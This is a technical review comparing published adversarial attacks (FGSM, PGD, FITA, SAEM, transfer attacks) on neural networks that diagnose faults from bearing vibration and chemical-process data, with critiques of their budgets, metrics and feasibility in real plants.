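Chen and Yan argue that the signal-to-noise ratio does not suit vibration signals, and they define a "cost" based on the energy that an outside source would have to add. But the formula they print is the signal-to-noise ratio again, averaged over segments of the signal and without the factor of ten. Their cost of 1.72 for FGSM on WDCNN is therefore about 17 decibels, which means that the signal has 52 times the energy of the disturbance. If 1.72 were in decibels, the disturbance would be almost as strong as the signal. The name is also misleading, because a lower "cost" means a larger disturbance.

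For PGD on WDCNN, the cost is 0.73, or about 7 decibels. PGD's disturbance therefore had nearly ten times the energy of FGSM's, which is consistent with a formula that has no ε to limit the size of the change. Because the two attacks were not held to the same limit, Chen and Yan's success rates do not show how much better PGD is when both attacks can make equally large changes.

Scaling the data to between 0 and 1 inflates these ratios further. Vibration swings around zero, but after scaling it swings around a value near 0.5, and this constant offset adds to the signal's energy. If the vibration itself has a root-mean-square value of 0.1 on this scale, its power is 0.01, while the offset adds 0.25. Removing the offset would then lower each ratio by 14 decibels, from 17 to about 3 for FGSM and from 7 to about −7 for PGD, so PGD's disturbance would be stronger than the vibration. This assumes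 that Chen and Yan calculated the energy on the scaled data, which the paper does not make clear. On the same assumptions, their unreported ε for FGSM was about 0.07.

| Study and attack | Setting | Signal-to-noise ratio | Typical size of disturbance, relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pozdnyakov and colleagues, any attack at full budget | ε = 0.06, standard deviation 1 | 24 dB | 6% |
| The same, largest budget | ε = 0.3, standard deviation 1 | 10 dB | 30% |
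| Lee and colleagues, at full budget | ε = 0.1, range −1 to 1, root-mean-square value 0.2 (assumed) | 6 dB | 50% |
| Chen and Yan, FGSM on WDCNN | cost 1.72, offset included | 17 dB | 14% |
| The same, offset removed | root-mean-square value 0.1 (assumed) | 3 dB | 70% |
| Chen and Yan, PGD on WDCNN | cost 0.73, offset included | 7 dB | 43% |
| The same, offset removed | root-mean-square value 0.1 (assumed) | −7 dB | 220% |

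The bearing budgets are in the range researchers use to test networks with random noise. *Vibration signal analysis for rolling bearings faults diagnosis*, for example, adds noise at signal-to-noise ratios of −6 to 6 decibels. An attack at 6 decibels is about as strong as the mildest noise in that test, and an attack at 24 decibels is far weaker.

### Who would notice the change?

Even for images, which people can check by eye, "imperceptible" is hard to measure, and Carlini and Wagner concede that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposes a stricter criterion that does not depend on the viewer. A change smaller than the sensor's precision should not affect a classifier's output. The paper's best-known example used an ε equal to the smallest step in an 8-bit image. The budgets in the bearing studies are far above that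 limit. A 16-bit converter divides its range into 65,536 steps, so if a window fills that range, ε = 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1 is about 3,300 steps.

Lee and colleagues plotted a vibration signal before and after several attacks and saw no difference in the waveform. This is weak evidence that the attacks would go unnoticed, since the waveforms of healthy and faulty bearings also looked alike in their plots. Engineers usually look at the frequency spectrum, which shows how strong the vibration is at each frequency.

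The attacks were easier to see in the frequency spectrum. Lee and colleagues used CWRU recordings sampled 48,000 times a second, in which healthy bearings had peaks at about 4.2 and 8.4 kilohertz. FGSM and PGD altered windows from a bearing with an inner-race fault so that the network classified them as normal, but the spectra of the altered windows lacked those peaks. An engineer could become suspicious without seeing the original recording, because the spectrum would not match the diagnosis. Lee and colleagues judged this from their plots and did not test it on engineers. They then designed an attack that imitates the spectrum of a healthy machine.

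How clearly a disturbance shows up in a spectrum depends on its pattern as well as its size. If each of 2,048 readings in a window is changed by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, the power spreads over about 1,000 frequency lines, each typically about 0.004 high. If the signs instead alternate regularly at one frequency, most of the power goes into a single line about 0.13 high, roughly thirty times as tall. A gradient-based disturbance probably falls between these two cases, because the network's kernels respond more to some frequencies than to others.

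The limit on each reading should also preserve the bursts that a ball makes each time it hits a pit. On a scale from −1 to 1, an attack with ε = 0.1 can reduce a spike of height 1 to no less than 0.9, though the quiet stretches between spikes change much more in proportion. A method that looks for the rhythm of the bursts, such as the envelope spectrum, may therefore still find the fault after the network has missed it. This is a prediction from the arithmetic, not a measured result.

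In an automated system, nobody may look at the signal, and "imperceptible" then means that the change does not set off an alarm. A simple alarm measures the overall vibration level. If the disturbance is unrelated to the signal, an attack at 24 decibels raises that level by about 0.2%, and one at 6 decibels by 12%. Both increases could easily pass for ordinary variation. An attack at −7 decibels raises the level to about 2.4 times normal, which is hard to miss.

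Process data are different because operators do watch trends in temperature and pressure. Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose their budgets to keep the changes hard to notice, but they scaled each variable by its standard deviation over data that include the faults. If a temperature normally varies by 0.1 degrees but swings so widely during faults that its overall standard deviation is 5 degrees, a budget of 0.06 allows a change of 0.3 degrees, three times the normal variation. FGSM could raise one reading by 0.3 degrees and lower the next by the same amount, adding a jump of 0.6 degrees that an operator who knew the trend might well notice.

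## How far does accuracy fall when the attacker has the model?

Attacks are usually strongest in the white-box setting, where the attacker has the network and its gradients. Most of the evidence for fault diagnosis comes from two studies. On bearing data, WDCNN classified at most 2.5% of its test windows correctly under Chen and Yan's attacks. On Tennessee Eastman data, an attack that changed no reading by more than 1.5% of a standard deviation cut the accuracy of Pozdnyakov and colleagues' temporal convolutional network (TCN) from 90% to 55%.

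### Six networks on the bearing data

Chen and Yan trained six networks on the ten-class CWRU task. Five are convolutional: WDCNN, a plain one-dimensional network (CNN1d), a deep residual network, and LeNet and AlexNet, both designed for image recognition. The sixth, BiLSTM, is a recurrent network that reads the window in both directions. They split 1,000 windows per class 60:20:20 into training, validation and test data, which gave a test set of 2,000 windows, 200 from each class. Every network scored at least 99.43% on the test set, though its windows came from bearings that had also supplied training windows.

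Chen and Yan report success rates, the share of windows on which an attack caused the intended wrong answer. For an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts, so subtracting its success rate from 100% gives the accuracy under attack to within about 0.6 points.

| Network | Untargeted FGSM | Untargeted PGD | Targeted FGSM | Targeted PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WDCNN | 97.50% | 99.90% | 15.85% | 29.55% |
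| LeNet | 79.95% | 99.95% | 0.05% | 9.95% |
| Deep residual network | 92.25% | 95.20% | 20.30% | 31.25% |
| AlexNet | 65.80% | 96.40% | 12.75% | 96.50% |
| CNN1d | 85.55% | 94.25% | 19.45% | 0% |
| BiLSTM | 81.45% | 92.15% | 1.35% | 5.45% |

These are averages over the test set. Chen and Yan also report a "best" rate for each attack, which reached 100% for five of the six networks under untargeted PGD. The "best" figures are all multiples of 1/64, allowing for rounding, so they probably come from the single batch of 64 windows on which the attack did best. They are a poor guide to how the attack does on a typical window.

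The untargeted columns show that all six networks are vulnerable, but they do not reliably show which is weakest, because the disturbances differed in energy. PGD's disturbances had between five and thirteen times the energy of FGSM's, depending on the network. FGSM's disturbances also varied between networks, with AlexNet's having about 1.5 times the energy of WDCNN's and BiLSTM's about 0.6 times. AlexNet resisted FGSM best despite facing the largest disturbances, but it failed almost completely under PGD.

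Chen and Yan did not test random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much of the damage came from the gradient. The earlier noise tests suggest that most of it did. WDCNN with very wide first-layer kernels averaged about 90% accuracy under random noise at −4 to 10 decibels. The FGSM disturbance that reduced WDCNN's accuracy to 2.5% was at about 17 decibels by Chen and Yan's formula, or about 3 decibels if the offset from their scaling is removed.

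Targeted attacks succeeded much less often, and all except PGD on AlexNet succeeded on less than a third of the windows. Chen and Yan do not say which class they targeted. They attribute the low rates to the data, because healthy windows look different from some of the faulty ones after scaling. Their table of true against predicted classes for the untargeted attacks is consistent with this, since the wrong predictions clustered in four classes: the two larger ball faults and the 0.021-inch faults of the inner and outer race.

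The 0% success rate for targeted PGD on CNN1d probably has a different cause, a fault in the attack such as steps of the wrong length. FGSM reached its target on 389 of the 2,000 windows with a single step. PGD was allowed about five times the energy and could change direction between steps, yet it never succeeded. A properly tuned PGD attack should succeed on most of the windows where FGSM does. If the attack was faulty, the other low targeted rates may also understate the danger. The targeted success rate of 96.5% on AlexNet shows that an attacker can sometimes choose the diagnosis almost at will.

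### The same recordings as pictures

Some diagnosis networks classify images made from the vibration signal. Ayas and Ayas (2023), in *The effects of adversarial machine learning attacks on bearing fault diagnosis*, converted CWRU recordings from all four motor loads into 64-by-64-pixel grey images and trained a residual network on 5,600 of them. The network scored 99.98% before any attack. They then altered the 1,600 test images, 160 per class, by at most one, two or three of the 255 brightness steps.

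They ran four untargeted attacks: FGSM, PGD, a Carlini–Wagner attack with a limit on how much each pixel can change, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD without the random start. All four had the same budget, so the attacks can be compared with each other, which Chen and Yan's figures do not allow.

| Budget | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 68.38% | 63.31% | 61.88% | 61.75% |
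| 2/255 | 47.81% | 37.38% | 35.19% | 34.63% |
| 3/255 | 31.81% | 10.00% | 14.00% | 10.06% |

Repeating the gradient step lowered accuracy by about seven points more than FGSM at the smallest budget and about 20 points more at the largest. A study that tested only FGSM at three brightness steps would have reported two or three times the accuracy that the network keeps under the repeated attack.

PGD is slightly weaker than BIM at the largest budget, probably because of its settings. Ayas and Ayas used 40 steps of 0.0005, so a pixel can move at most 0.02 in total. At a budget of 3/255, the allowed range is 0.0235 wide, so a pixel that starts at random near the wrong end cannot reach the other. At 2/255 the range is only 0.0157 wide, and the two attacks are almost level.

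Ayas and Ayas attacked the images after conversion from the sensor signal. They did not test whether an attacker who could alter only the signal could produce the same changes in the images.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Pozdnyakov and colleagues made the most systematic comparison so far. Besides the TCN and the fully connected network, they trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network with about 205,000 weights. They used validation data to choose the network sizes and training times, stopping after 20 passes through the training set for the fully connected network, 10 for the TCN and 5 for the GRU. They then ran the same attacks on each network at 20 evenly spaced budgets from ε = 0.015 to ε = 0.3.

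One of these attacks is random noise with the same energy as an FGSM disturbance, a control that the bearing studies lack. At ε = 0.015, or about 36 decibels, the TCN's accuracy was 89% under random noise, against 90% on unaltered data. It fell to 57% under FGSM and 55% under PGD. For a temperature with a standard deviation of 5 degrees over the whole data set, this ε allows a change of 0.075 degrees.

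Doubling the budget to 0.03 reduced the TCN's accuracy to 83% under noise and 47% under PGD. At 0.06, noise alone reduced it to 55%, and PGD reduced it only 13 points further, to 42%. The evidence that these networks are specifically vulnerable to adversarial attacks therefore comes from the two smallest budgets. At larger budgets, they fail under almost any disturbance of that size.

These networks tolerate far less noise than the bearing networks, which is surprising. In a purely linear detector with 1,664 inputs, a perturbation with chosen signs would be about 41 times as effective as one with random signs, but for the TCN, random noise needed only four times PGD's budget to reach the same 55%.

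The scaling of the data may be responsible, since it allows changes that are large compared with the normal variation of variables that stay steady except during faults. Each chemical analysis value should also repeat for two to five readings until the next analysis arrives, so noise that jumps up and down at every reading produces a pattern absent from the training data.

Attacked accuracy at two budgets, for all three networks, was as follows.

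| Attack | TCN, ε = 0.06 | GRU, ε = 0.06 | Fully connected, ε = 0.06 | TCN, ε = 0.3 | GRU, ε = 0.3 | Fully connected, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 55% | 54% | 76% | 42% | 40% | 50% |
| FGSM | 44% | 46% | 51% | 31% | 30% | 46% |
| PGD | 42% | 42% | 47% | 29% | 14% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 48% | 41% | 40% | 31% | 26% | 24% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 43% | 45% | 40% | 19% | 22% | 24% |

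Accuracy falls steeply at first and then more slowly. PGD cut the TCN's accuracy by 35 points at the first budget, 0.015, and by only 26 more over the next nineteen budgets. The benchmark has no budget between zero and 0.015, so it does not show the smallest change that lowers accuracy.

The fully connected network's 46% accuracy under PGD is misleading. It stayed at exactly 46% for every reported budget from 0.09 to 0.3, while DeepFool reduced it to 24%. PGD probably stalled, since more than tripling the budget did not lower accuracy any further. When a network is very confident in its prediction, the tiny cross-entropy gradient may be rounded to zero. Its sign is then also zero, so neither FGSM nor PGD changes that window. DeepFool uses the differences between the class outputs and may avoid this problem. Pozdnyakov and colleagues do not state how many steps PGD took, so too few steps could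 also have affected the other results.

In the published tables, the DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner figures for the fully connected network are identical at all eleven budgets, while for the other two networks they differ. Two such different methods are unlikely to agree so closely, so one row may be a copy of the other.

### Which of these falls can be compared

The table puts the convolutional results side by side, with one network from each study.

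| Study and network | Clean accuracy | Attack | Budget | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Yan, WDCNN on vibration | above 99% | FGSM | about 17 dB, ε not stated | 2.5% |
| | | PGD | about 7 dB, ε not stated | 0.1% |
| Ayas and Ayas, residual network on images | 99.98% | FGSM | ε = 1/255 | 68.38% |
| | | PGD | ε = 1/255 | 61.88% |
| | | FGSM | ε = 3/255 | 31.81% |
| | | PGD | ε = 3/255 | 14.00% |
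| Pozdnyakov and colleagues, TCN on process data | 90% | Random noise | ε = 0.015 | 89% |
| | | FGSM | ε = 0.015 | 57% |
| | | PGD | ε = 0.015 | 55% |
| | | Random noise | ε = 0.06 | 55% |
| | | FGSM | ε = 0.06 | 44% |
| | | PGD | ε = 0.06 | 42% |

Rows from Ayas and Ayas with the same budget can be compared, as can rows from Pozdnyakov and colleagues. Chen and Yan's FGSM and PGD rows are not comparable because PGD made much larger changes. Comparisons between studies are weaker still. WDCNN's 2.5% does not show that it is more fragile than the residual network on images, because Chen and Yan's FGSM changed each reading by about 0.07, by the earlier rough estimate, which is some six times the largest change that Ayas and Ayas allowed. The CWRU baseline also depends on familiar bearings, and the process data involve a different task, with 29 classes.

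More recent bearing studies add nothing to these white-box figures. Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both computed their attacks on surrogate models.

### Are convolutional networks worse than the others?

An attacker with the model can try every method and keep the one that works best, so the fair way to compare the three networks on the Tennessee Eastman data is by the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved. At ε = 0.06, this is 42% for the TCN, 41% for the GRU and 40% for the fully connected network. At ε = 0.3, the largest budget, it is 19%, 14% and 24%. PGD alone makes the fully connected network look far more robust than the others at that budget, with 46% against 29% for the TCN and 14% for the GRU. Only the clean accuracies are reported with a spread (about one point for the TCN), so differences of a point or two under attack are not meaningful. The gaps at ε = 0.3 may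 be real, but the networks have already lost most of their usefulness at that budget.

Under random noise at ε = 0.06, the fully connected network kept 76% accuracy, about 20 points more than the other two. This advantage disappeared when the perturbations followed the gradient.

Chen and Yan's recurrent network, BiLSTM, was not clearly harder to attack either. Untargeted PGD had its lowest success rate of the six networks against BiLSTM, 92.15%, but the disturbances were also the weakest in that test.

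The evidence most favourable to recurrent networks comes from *RES-HD* (Gungor, Rosing and Aksanli, 2022), which divides clean accuracy by attacked accuracy, so a larger number means a bigger loss. On drive-end CWRU data, the average ratio was 1.42 for a GRU and 1.52 for another recurrent network, but between 2.30 and 2.77 for hybrids that contain a complete WDCNN alongside a recurrent layer. However, *RES-HD* computed every attack on a separate WDCNN. Gungor and colleagues suggest that the hybrids may have lost more accuracy because they resembled that network. An attacker with the recurrent networks' own gradients might do as well against them. *RES-HD* gives only these ratios and no accuracies, so it has no row in the table.

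### What a single accuracy figure hides

Accuracy counts a missed fault, a false alarm and a wrongly named fault as the same error, although they matter differently to a plant.

An attack that only hides faults and leaves healthy windows alone cannot push accuracy below the share of healthy windows in the data, because the network still gets those windows right. In Chen and Yan's balanced test set, that minimum is 10%. An untargeted attack can push accuracy lower because it also causes false alarms. PGD left WDCNN with two correct windows out of 2,000, so at least 198 of the 200 healthy windows must have received a fault label. This figure does not show how many faulty windows the network called healthy.

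Ayas and Ayas also used a balanced test set. Their network's 10.00% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack equals 160 correct images out of 1,600, the size of one class. The network may have classified one class correctly and failed on the other nine, but they publish no breakdown by class. If so, it would have missed every fault if the surviving class was "healthy", or raised a false alarm for every healthy machine if that class was a fault.

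The share of healthy windows is harder to establish for the Tennessee Eastman data. Pozdnyakov and colleagues describe runs that pass from a normal state to a faulty one, but do not state how many windows are healthy. Their demonstration software, described in *AADMIP* (2024), lists 2,800 runs for this data set, exactly 100 for each of the 28 faults. That leaves no separate healthy runs, so the healthy windows must come from the early part of each run, before the fault begins. The faults are equally common, but healthy windows are probably much more common than windows of any one fault.

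Suppose, for illustration, that each fault starts after 30 of the 100 hours. Then 30% of the windows are healthy and each fault accounts for 2.5%. A network that always answered "healthy" would score 30%, about the same as the TCN under PGD at the largest budget. The TCN's 55% at the smallest budget could result from very different errors. The network might classify every healthy window correctly but only 36% of the faulty ones, in which case many faults could go unnoticed. Or it might classify 79% of the faulty windows correctly but raise a false alarm on every healthy one, which would soon lead operators to switch it off. The GRU's 14% under PGD at the largest budget would mean that at least half of the healthy windows raised a false alarm.

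Accuracy also scores each window separately, but a fault in a plant spans many windows. In the same illustration, a fault continues for 70 hours, or 1,400 readings, and the network gives a diagnosis at each one. If an attack scattered the wrong answers over many classes, an operator who took the most frequent answer over an hour could still find the fault, even with fewer than half the windows right. If all the wrong answers were "healthy", the operator would miss the fault at the same accuracy. Taking the most frequent answer would fail in both cases for WDCNN under PGD, because the network classified almost no window in its test set correctly.

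A table of true against predicted classes would settle most of this, and Chen and Yan published one for their untargeted attacks. The *AADMIP* software displays the plant's true and predicted states side by side during a run, so it could show which faults are missed, but its published comparison of networks gives only one overall score for each budget.

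## Do attacks work when the attacker does not have the model?

Attacks often work without access to the model, though less reliably than white-box attacks, and much depends on whether the attacker needs a particular wrong diagnosis or will accept any. On the Tennessee Eastman data, an attack computed on a stand-in network reduced the undefended TCN's accuracy to 46% at ε = 0.06, compared with 44% when the same method used the TCN's own gradients. On bearing data, a standard attack aimed at a chosen diagnosis fooled the stand-in network it was computed on but hardly affected other networks. Two newer attacks, which also reshape the signal's frequency content, did more damage.

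### How a transfer attack works

A transfer attack uses the gradients of a surrogate model in place of the target's. The strict definition in *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which studies how robust networks become better surrogates, also requires that the attacker send the target no queries while computing the disturbance. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target one input after another and uses the outputs to adjust the disturbance.

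An attacker can train the surrogate on recordings with known faults, such as a public data set, or on labels from the target itself. In the second method, called distillation, the attacker records the target's inputs and outputs and trains the surrogate to give the same outputs. The surrogate doesn't need the same architecture as the target.

The attacker's copy of the model, called a surrogate, is usually imperfect. *HKD-ACPA* (2026), which attacks neural detectors in power grids, reports how closely its surrogates' decisions matched the target's. This fidelity score ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. One type of surrogate scored 0.85 on a small test grid and 0.72 on a larger one.

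### A surrogate for the chemical plant

Pozdnyakov and colleagues trained a fully connected surrogate on the inputs and outputs of each of their three networks. They ran FGSM on each surrogate and fed the altered windows to the corresponding original network. Accuracy before any attack was 89 to 91%.

| Target | Budget | Random noise | FGSM on the surrogate | FGSM on the target itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
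| TCN | ε = 0.015 | 89% | 62% | 57% |
| TCN | ε = 0.06 | 55% | 46% | 44% |
| GRU | ε = 0.015 | 90% | 71% | 55% |
| GRU | ε = 0.06 | 54% | 49% | 46% |
| Fully connected | ε = 0.015 | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Fully connected | ε = 0.06 | 76% | 50% | 51% |

The near-tie for the TCN at ε = 0.06 is weaker evidence than it looks, because random noise of that size already reduces accuracy to 55%. The results at the smaller ε are stronger evidence. There, random noise lowers the TCN's accuracy by one point, the surrogate attack lowers it by 28, and FGSM on the TCN itself lowers it by 33. The surrogate was a poorer substitute for the GRU, whose accuracy fell by 20 points under the surrogate attack and 36 under FGSM on the GRU itself.

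At the largest budget, ε = 0.3, the surrogate attack reduced the fully connected network's accuracy to 31%, while FGSM and PGD on the network itself both reduced it to only 46%. The two white-box attacks must therefore have missed errors that were possible within the same budget. This supports the earlier suspicion that the network's own gradients had become too small to use. Surrogate attacks don't need the target's gradients, so they are a useful check on defences that hide them.

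Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider this kind of attack the easiest to carry out and potentially the most dangerous. Whether they are right depends on how much data the attacker needs, and they don't report how many windows the surrogate was trained on. An attacker who intercepted a real plant's data would get mostly healthy operation, with few or no examples of most faults, so the surrogate might be unreliable on the windows worth attacking.

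### Bearings: aiming at a chosen diagnosis

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest transfer test on bearings. They trained six networks: a fully connected network, a TCN, WDCNN, another one-dimensional convolutional network (CNN1D), and two hybrids of recurrent and convolutional layers, LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN. They used each network in turn as the surrogate for attacks on the other five. They merged all fault sizes and motor loads, which left only four classes (healthy, ball, inner-race and outer-race fault). The data came from CWRU and from their own test rig, which has three bearings, so each bearing's signal includes vibration from its neighbours.

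With WDCNN as the surrogate, the macro-F1 scores under targeted attacks were as follows.

| Target | CWRU, PGD | CWRU, FITA | Own rig, PGD | Own rig, FITA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.997 | 0.889 | 0.896 | 0.685 |
| TCN | 0.998 | 0.926 | 0.842 | 0.631 |
| LSTM-FCN | 1.000 | 0.728 | 0.896 | 0.681 |
| GRU-FCN | 0.997 | 0.684 | 0.904 | 0.685 |
| CNN1D | 0.999 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.530 |

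On CWRU, targeted PGD did almost nothing to the other networks. FITA, the attack that Lee and colleagues designed, left them at 0.68 to 0.93. (FITA stands for frequency information-based transfer attack.)

PGD transferred much better when any wrong diagnosis counted as a success. With WDCNN again as the surrogate, it left the same five networks at 0.51 to 0.81 on CWRU, and FITA left them at 0.45 to 0.65. Lee and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, but the targeted attacks had the same budget and did no harm, so the damage from untargeted PGD probably came from the direction of the changes rather than their size.

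Chen and Yan saw a similar gap when the attacker had full access to the networks, with targeted attacks usually failing and untargeted ones usually succeeding. An attacker without the model can therefore make a diagnosis system unreliable more easily than hide a particular fault. Besides F1 scores, which do not measure how often FITA hid a fault, Lee and colleagues plotted success rates for each pair of true and chosen states. FITA outperformed the other attacks most clearly at getting the three faults diagnosed as "normal".

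### FITA: imitating another machine state's spectrum

Lee and colleagues start from the fact that a fault changes the frequency spectrum of the vibration, regardless of which network classifies the signal. A disturbance that changes the spectrum in the right way should therefore mislead many networks, while one computed from a single network's gradient may exploit quirks specific to that network.

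The attacker first computes an average spectrum φ for each machine state from labelled recordings. They then run the PGD loop on the surrogate with a loss that has two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + β · max(‖F − φ_own‖² − ‖F − φ_other‖² + ξ, 0)

F is the spectrum of the altered window, φ_own is the average for its true state, and φ_other is the average for a different state, which the attacker can pick at random or on purpose. Each step changes the readings to raise the total. Raising the cross-entropy makes the surrogate's answer wrong. Raising the second term, called a triplet loss, moves the spectrum away from the true state and towards the other one. Lee and colleagues avoided a term that only pushes the spectrum away, because the result might not resemble any machine state. They set the weight β to 100 and the margin ξ to 1.

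In one example, FITA raised the two healthy-bearing peaks that were missing from the spectrum after FGSM and PGD, so an engineer who checked the spectrum against the diagnosis would have less reason to be suspicious.

The printed formula has a weakness, because the triplet term is zero, and has no gradient, for any window whose spectrum is closer to its own state's average than to the other state's by more than the margin. FITA would therefore start as an ordinary attack on such windows. The term still had an effect, since the targets' scores fell gradually as Lee and colleagues increased β. It may be above zero for many windows, because each average pools three fault sizes and four loads, or the code may differ from the formula.

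### SAEM: changing the spectrogram

Kim and colleagues, including many of the same researchers, had published a related method a year earlier, called the spectrogram-aware ensemble method (SAEM). A spectrogram shows the spectrum of each short, overlapping segment of a signal, so it records how the frequencies change over time. SAEM also adds a second term to the cross-entropy. This term grows as the altered window's spectrogram becomes less similar to the original's and more similar to that of a randomly chosen window from another class.

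Shorter segments show more precisely when a burst happens but less precisely which frequencies it contains. At 48,000 readings a second, a segment of 128 readings lasts 2.7 milliseconds and separates frequencies about 375 hertz apart, while one of 1,024 readings lasts 21 milliseconds and separates frequencies 47 hertz apart. Kim and colleagues found that the best length depended on the surrogate and the target, so they combined several lengths in one attack, which is why its name includes "ensemble".

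Combining segment lengths in an ensemble added little. With WDCNN as the surrogate, SAEM lowered the targets' accuracy by an average of 42 points with the best single length (512 readings), 43 points with the best combination (128 and 1,024), and 41 points with all four lengths tested. Nearly all the gain over PGD came from including the spectrogram, provided the segments were not very short. With segments of four readings, the drop was only 24 points.

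Kim and colleagues then tested all 20 pairings of surrogate and target among five networks, with untargeted attacks and ε = 0.1. The average drops in accuracy, in points, were:

| Attack | CWRU | Own rig |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 24 | 28 |
| PGD | 22 | 32 |
| NIA, an attack from speech recognition | 29 | 33 |
| SAEM | 41 | 38 |

SAEM's lead over PGD shrinks from 19 points on CWRU to 6 on the rig. The 19-point lead is uncertain because the CWRU figures for PGD match those for a fifth attack, TIFGSM, in all 20 pairings. One column may be a copy of the other.

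PGD transferred no better than FGSM on CWRU here, although it is the stronger attack when the attacker has the model. Kim and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the surrogate. PGD raised the surrogate's loss quickly but barely changed the spectrogram, and in some pairings of surrogate and target, more PGD steps did less damage to the target. Using enough steps for a reliable white-box test can therefore make the attack too weak in a transfer test.

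### The same attack on different networks and data

An average over pairings hides large differences. On CWRU, WDCNN scored about 0.97 under targeted FITA, whichever of the other five networks was the surrogate. On Lee and colleagues' rig, it scored only 0.69 to 0.81 under the same attack. Its score there without an attack was probably close to 1, since it scored 1.000 under the weakest attack in the comparison with every surrogate.

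The CWRU data may therefore make WDCNN look safer than it is, although SAEM had a larger effect on CWRU. It lowered WDCNN's accuracy by 28 or 29 points there and by 3 to 23 points on recordings from what appears to be the same rig. SAEM did not need to reach a chosen class, which may explain part of the difference. In Lee and colleagues' own untargeted test, FITA left WDCNN's accuracy at 0.78 to 0.93 on CWRU and 0.73 to 0.95 on the rig, so neither data set was clearly harder.

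WDCNN was the most resistant target in most of these tests, but a single FGSM step reduced its accuracy to 2.5% when Chen and Yan used its own gradients. Its resistance to transferred attacks may mean only that its weak points differed from those of the surrogates.

Attacks transferred between similar networks can work almost as well as white-box attacks. LSTM-FCN and GRU-FCN are nearly the same network apart from the type of recurrent layer. On the rig, untargeted PGD computed on either one reduced the other's F1 score to 0.000, so it classified no window correctly. FITA reduced the score to between 0.34 and 0.38. PGD did more damage than FITA in 12 of the 30 pairings on the rig, all between convolutional or recurrent networks. FITA did more in the other 18, including every pairing with the fully connected network. An attacker may do best with PGD if they can guess the target's architecture,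 and has more reason to use FITA if they can't.

### Why attacks transfer

*Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receviers* (2024), which concerns neural networks in radio receivers, attributes the success of a transfer attack to how vulnerable the target is and how good the surrogate is. A good surrogate has gradients that point in nearly the same direction as the target's, and a loss that varies little, which keeps the search for a disturbance stable. If the surrogate is identical to the target, the attack is white-box.

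The linear detector from the discussion of FGSM shows how closely the surrogate's gradients have to match the target's. With ε = 0.1 and every sign correct, the attack lowered the detector's total by 2.05, and a fall of just over 1 was enough to change the answer. If the surrogate gives the correct sign for only a share *p* of the readings, the wrong signs cancel some of the right ones, and the total falls by (2*p* − 1) × 2.05. The attack then works if *p* is above about 74%. At 60% the total falls by only 0.41, which is too little to change the answer but still nine times the typical effect of random signs.

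Gungor and colleagues' results fit this account. They computed all their attacks on a WDCNN. On drive-end CWRU data, hybrids that contained a whole WDCNN kept roughly 36 to 43% of their accuracy under these attacks. Recurrent networks with only a single wide convolutional layer in front kept 63 to 65%, nearly as much as purely recurrent networks.

Attacks can also transfer poorly. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) attacked neural networks that predict the flow of heat and coolant in nuclear plants, and only 2 to 36% of attacks carried over from one architecture to another. The paper suggests combining several different architectures as a defence, since an input computed for one is unlikely to fool all of them. That does not stop an attacker who can query the combined system, because the paper's attacks needed no gradients, only repeated evaluations of the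 model, and took about two minutes each. Whether an attacker could make that many queries to a plant's diagnosis system depends on how they reach it.

### The attacker's data

All the bearing studies give the attacker good data. Gungor and colleagues assume the attacker has both the training and the test data. Kim and colleagues assume a public data set is available, and leave limits on the attacker's access to training data for future work. Lee and colleagues need labelled recordings of every machine state to compute FITA's average spectra, and describe no separate data set for the attacker.

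Training the surrogate and the target on the same CWRU recordings probably makes the attacks look more effective than they would be in a plant. Both networks can learn to recognise the same few bearings, so their gradients may agree partly because of features that exist only in that data set. A real attacker would train on other bearings, perhaps on another machine, and networks often do badly when moved between bearings even without an attack. If the surrogate cannot diagnose the plant's bearings, the attacker has little reason to trust its gradients. But a smaller perturbation may be enough to fool a target that already has low confidence on new bearings. None of the bearing studies tested which effect is larger by training the surrogate on one set of bearings and attacking a target trained on another.

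Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks on Imperfect Deep Neural Networks in Fault Classification*, assume the opposite, that industrial data are scarce and flawed, so both the target and the surrogate make mistakes even before an attack. If the network has already misdiagnosed a window, an untargeted attack that pushes it away from that diagnosis may push it into the right one. On the Tennessee Eastman data, where the networks are about 90% accurate, this could happen to about one window in ten.

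Jiang and colleagues' solution, the iterative targeted attack, replaces the single push with a list of targets. They first evaluate the classifier and compute a classification confidence score. They use this score and the probabilities predicted for the data to choose which wrong labels to target and in what order. The attack then uses gradient steps to reach each target in turn. They report that it outperformed existing attacks on a benchmark data set and in an industrial case.

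## Could someone carry out such an attack in a working plant?

Such an attack is possible in principle, but the attacker has to change sensor data before the network reads it, and having a copy of the model does not give them that access. In the experiments on bearings and on the Tennessee Eastman process, researchers skipped this step by altering stored data and feeding it straight to the network. Intruders have reached controllers and operators' screens in real plants, most recently in 2026, but none of the recorded incidents appears to have involved an adversarial example against a diagnosis model.

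### From the sensor to the engineer

Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, describe how readings travel through a Greek fibre factory. A sensor on the housing of a ventilation fan sends vibration and temperature to monitoring software. A programmable logic controller (PLC), the small industrial computer that runs the motor's drive, passes speed and current to the SCADA system that operators use to supervise the plant. A server called a historian stores both sets of readings, and engineers export files from it to build diagnosis models.

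In other plants, the network runs closer to the machine. According to *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, some modern controllers and edge devices (small computers near the machine) run light models. Models for predictive maintenance more often use data from the historian, the plant's database of past measurements.

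| Point on the route | What an attacker could alter there | Access this takes |
|---|---|---|
| Machine or sensor | The physical signal, usually at one sensor | Presence at the machine |
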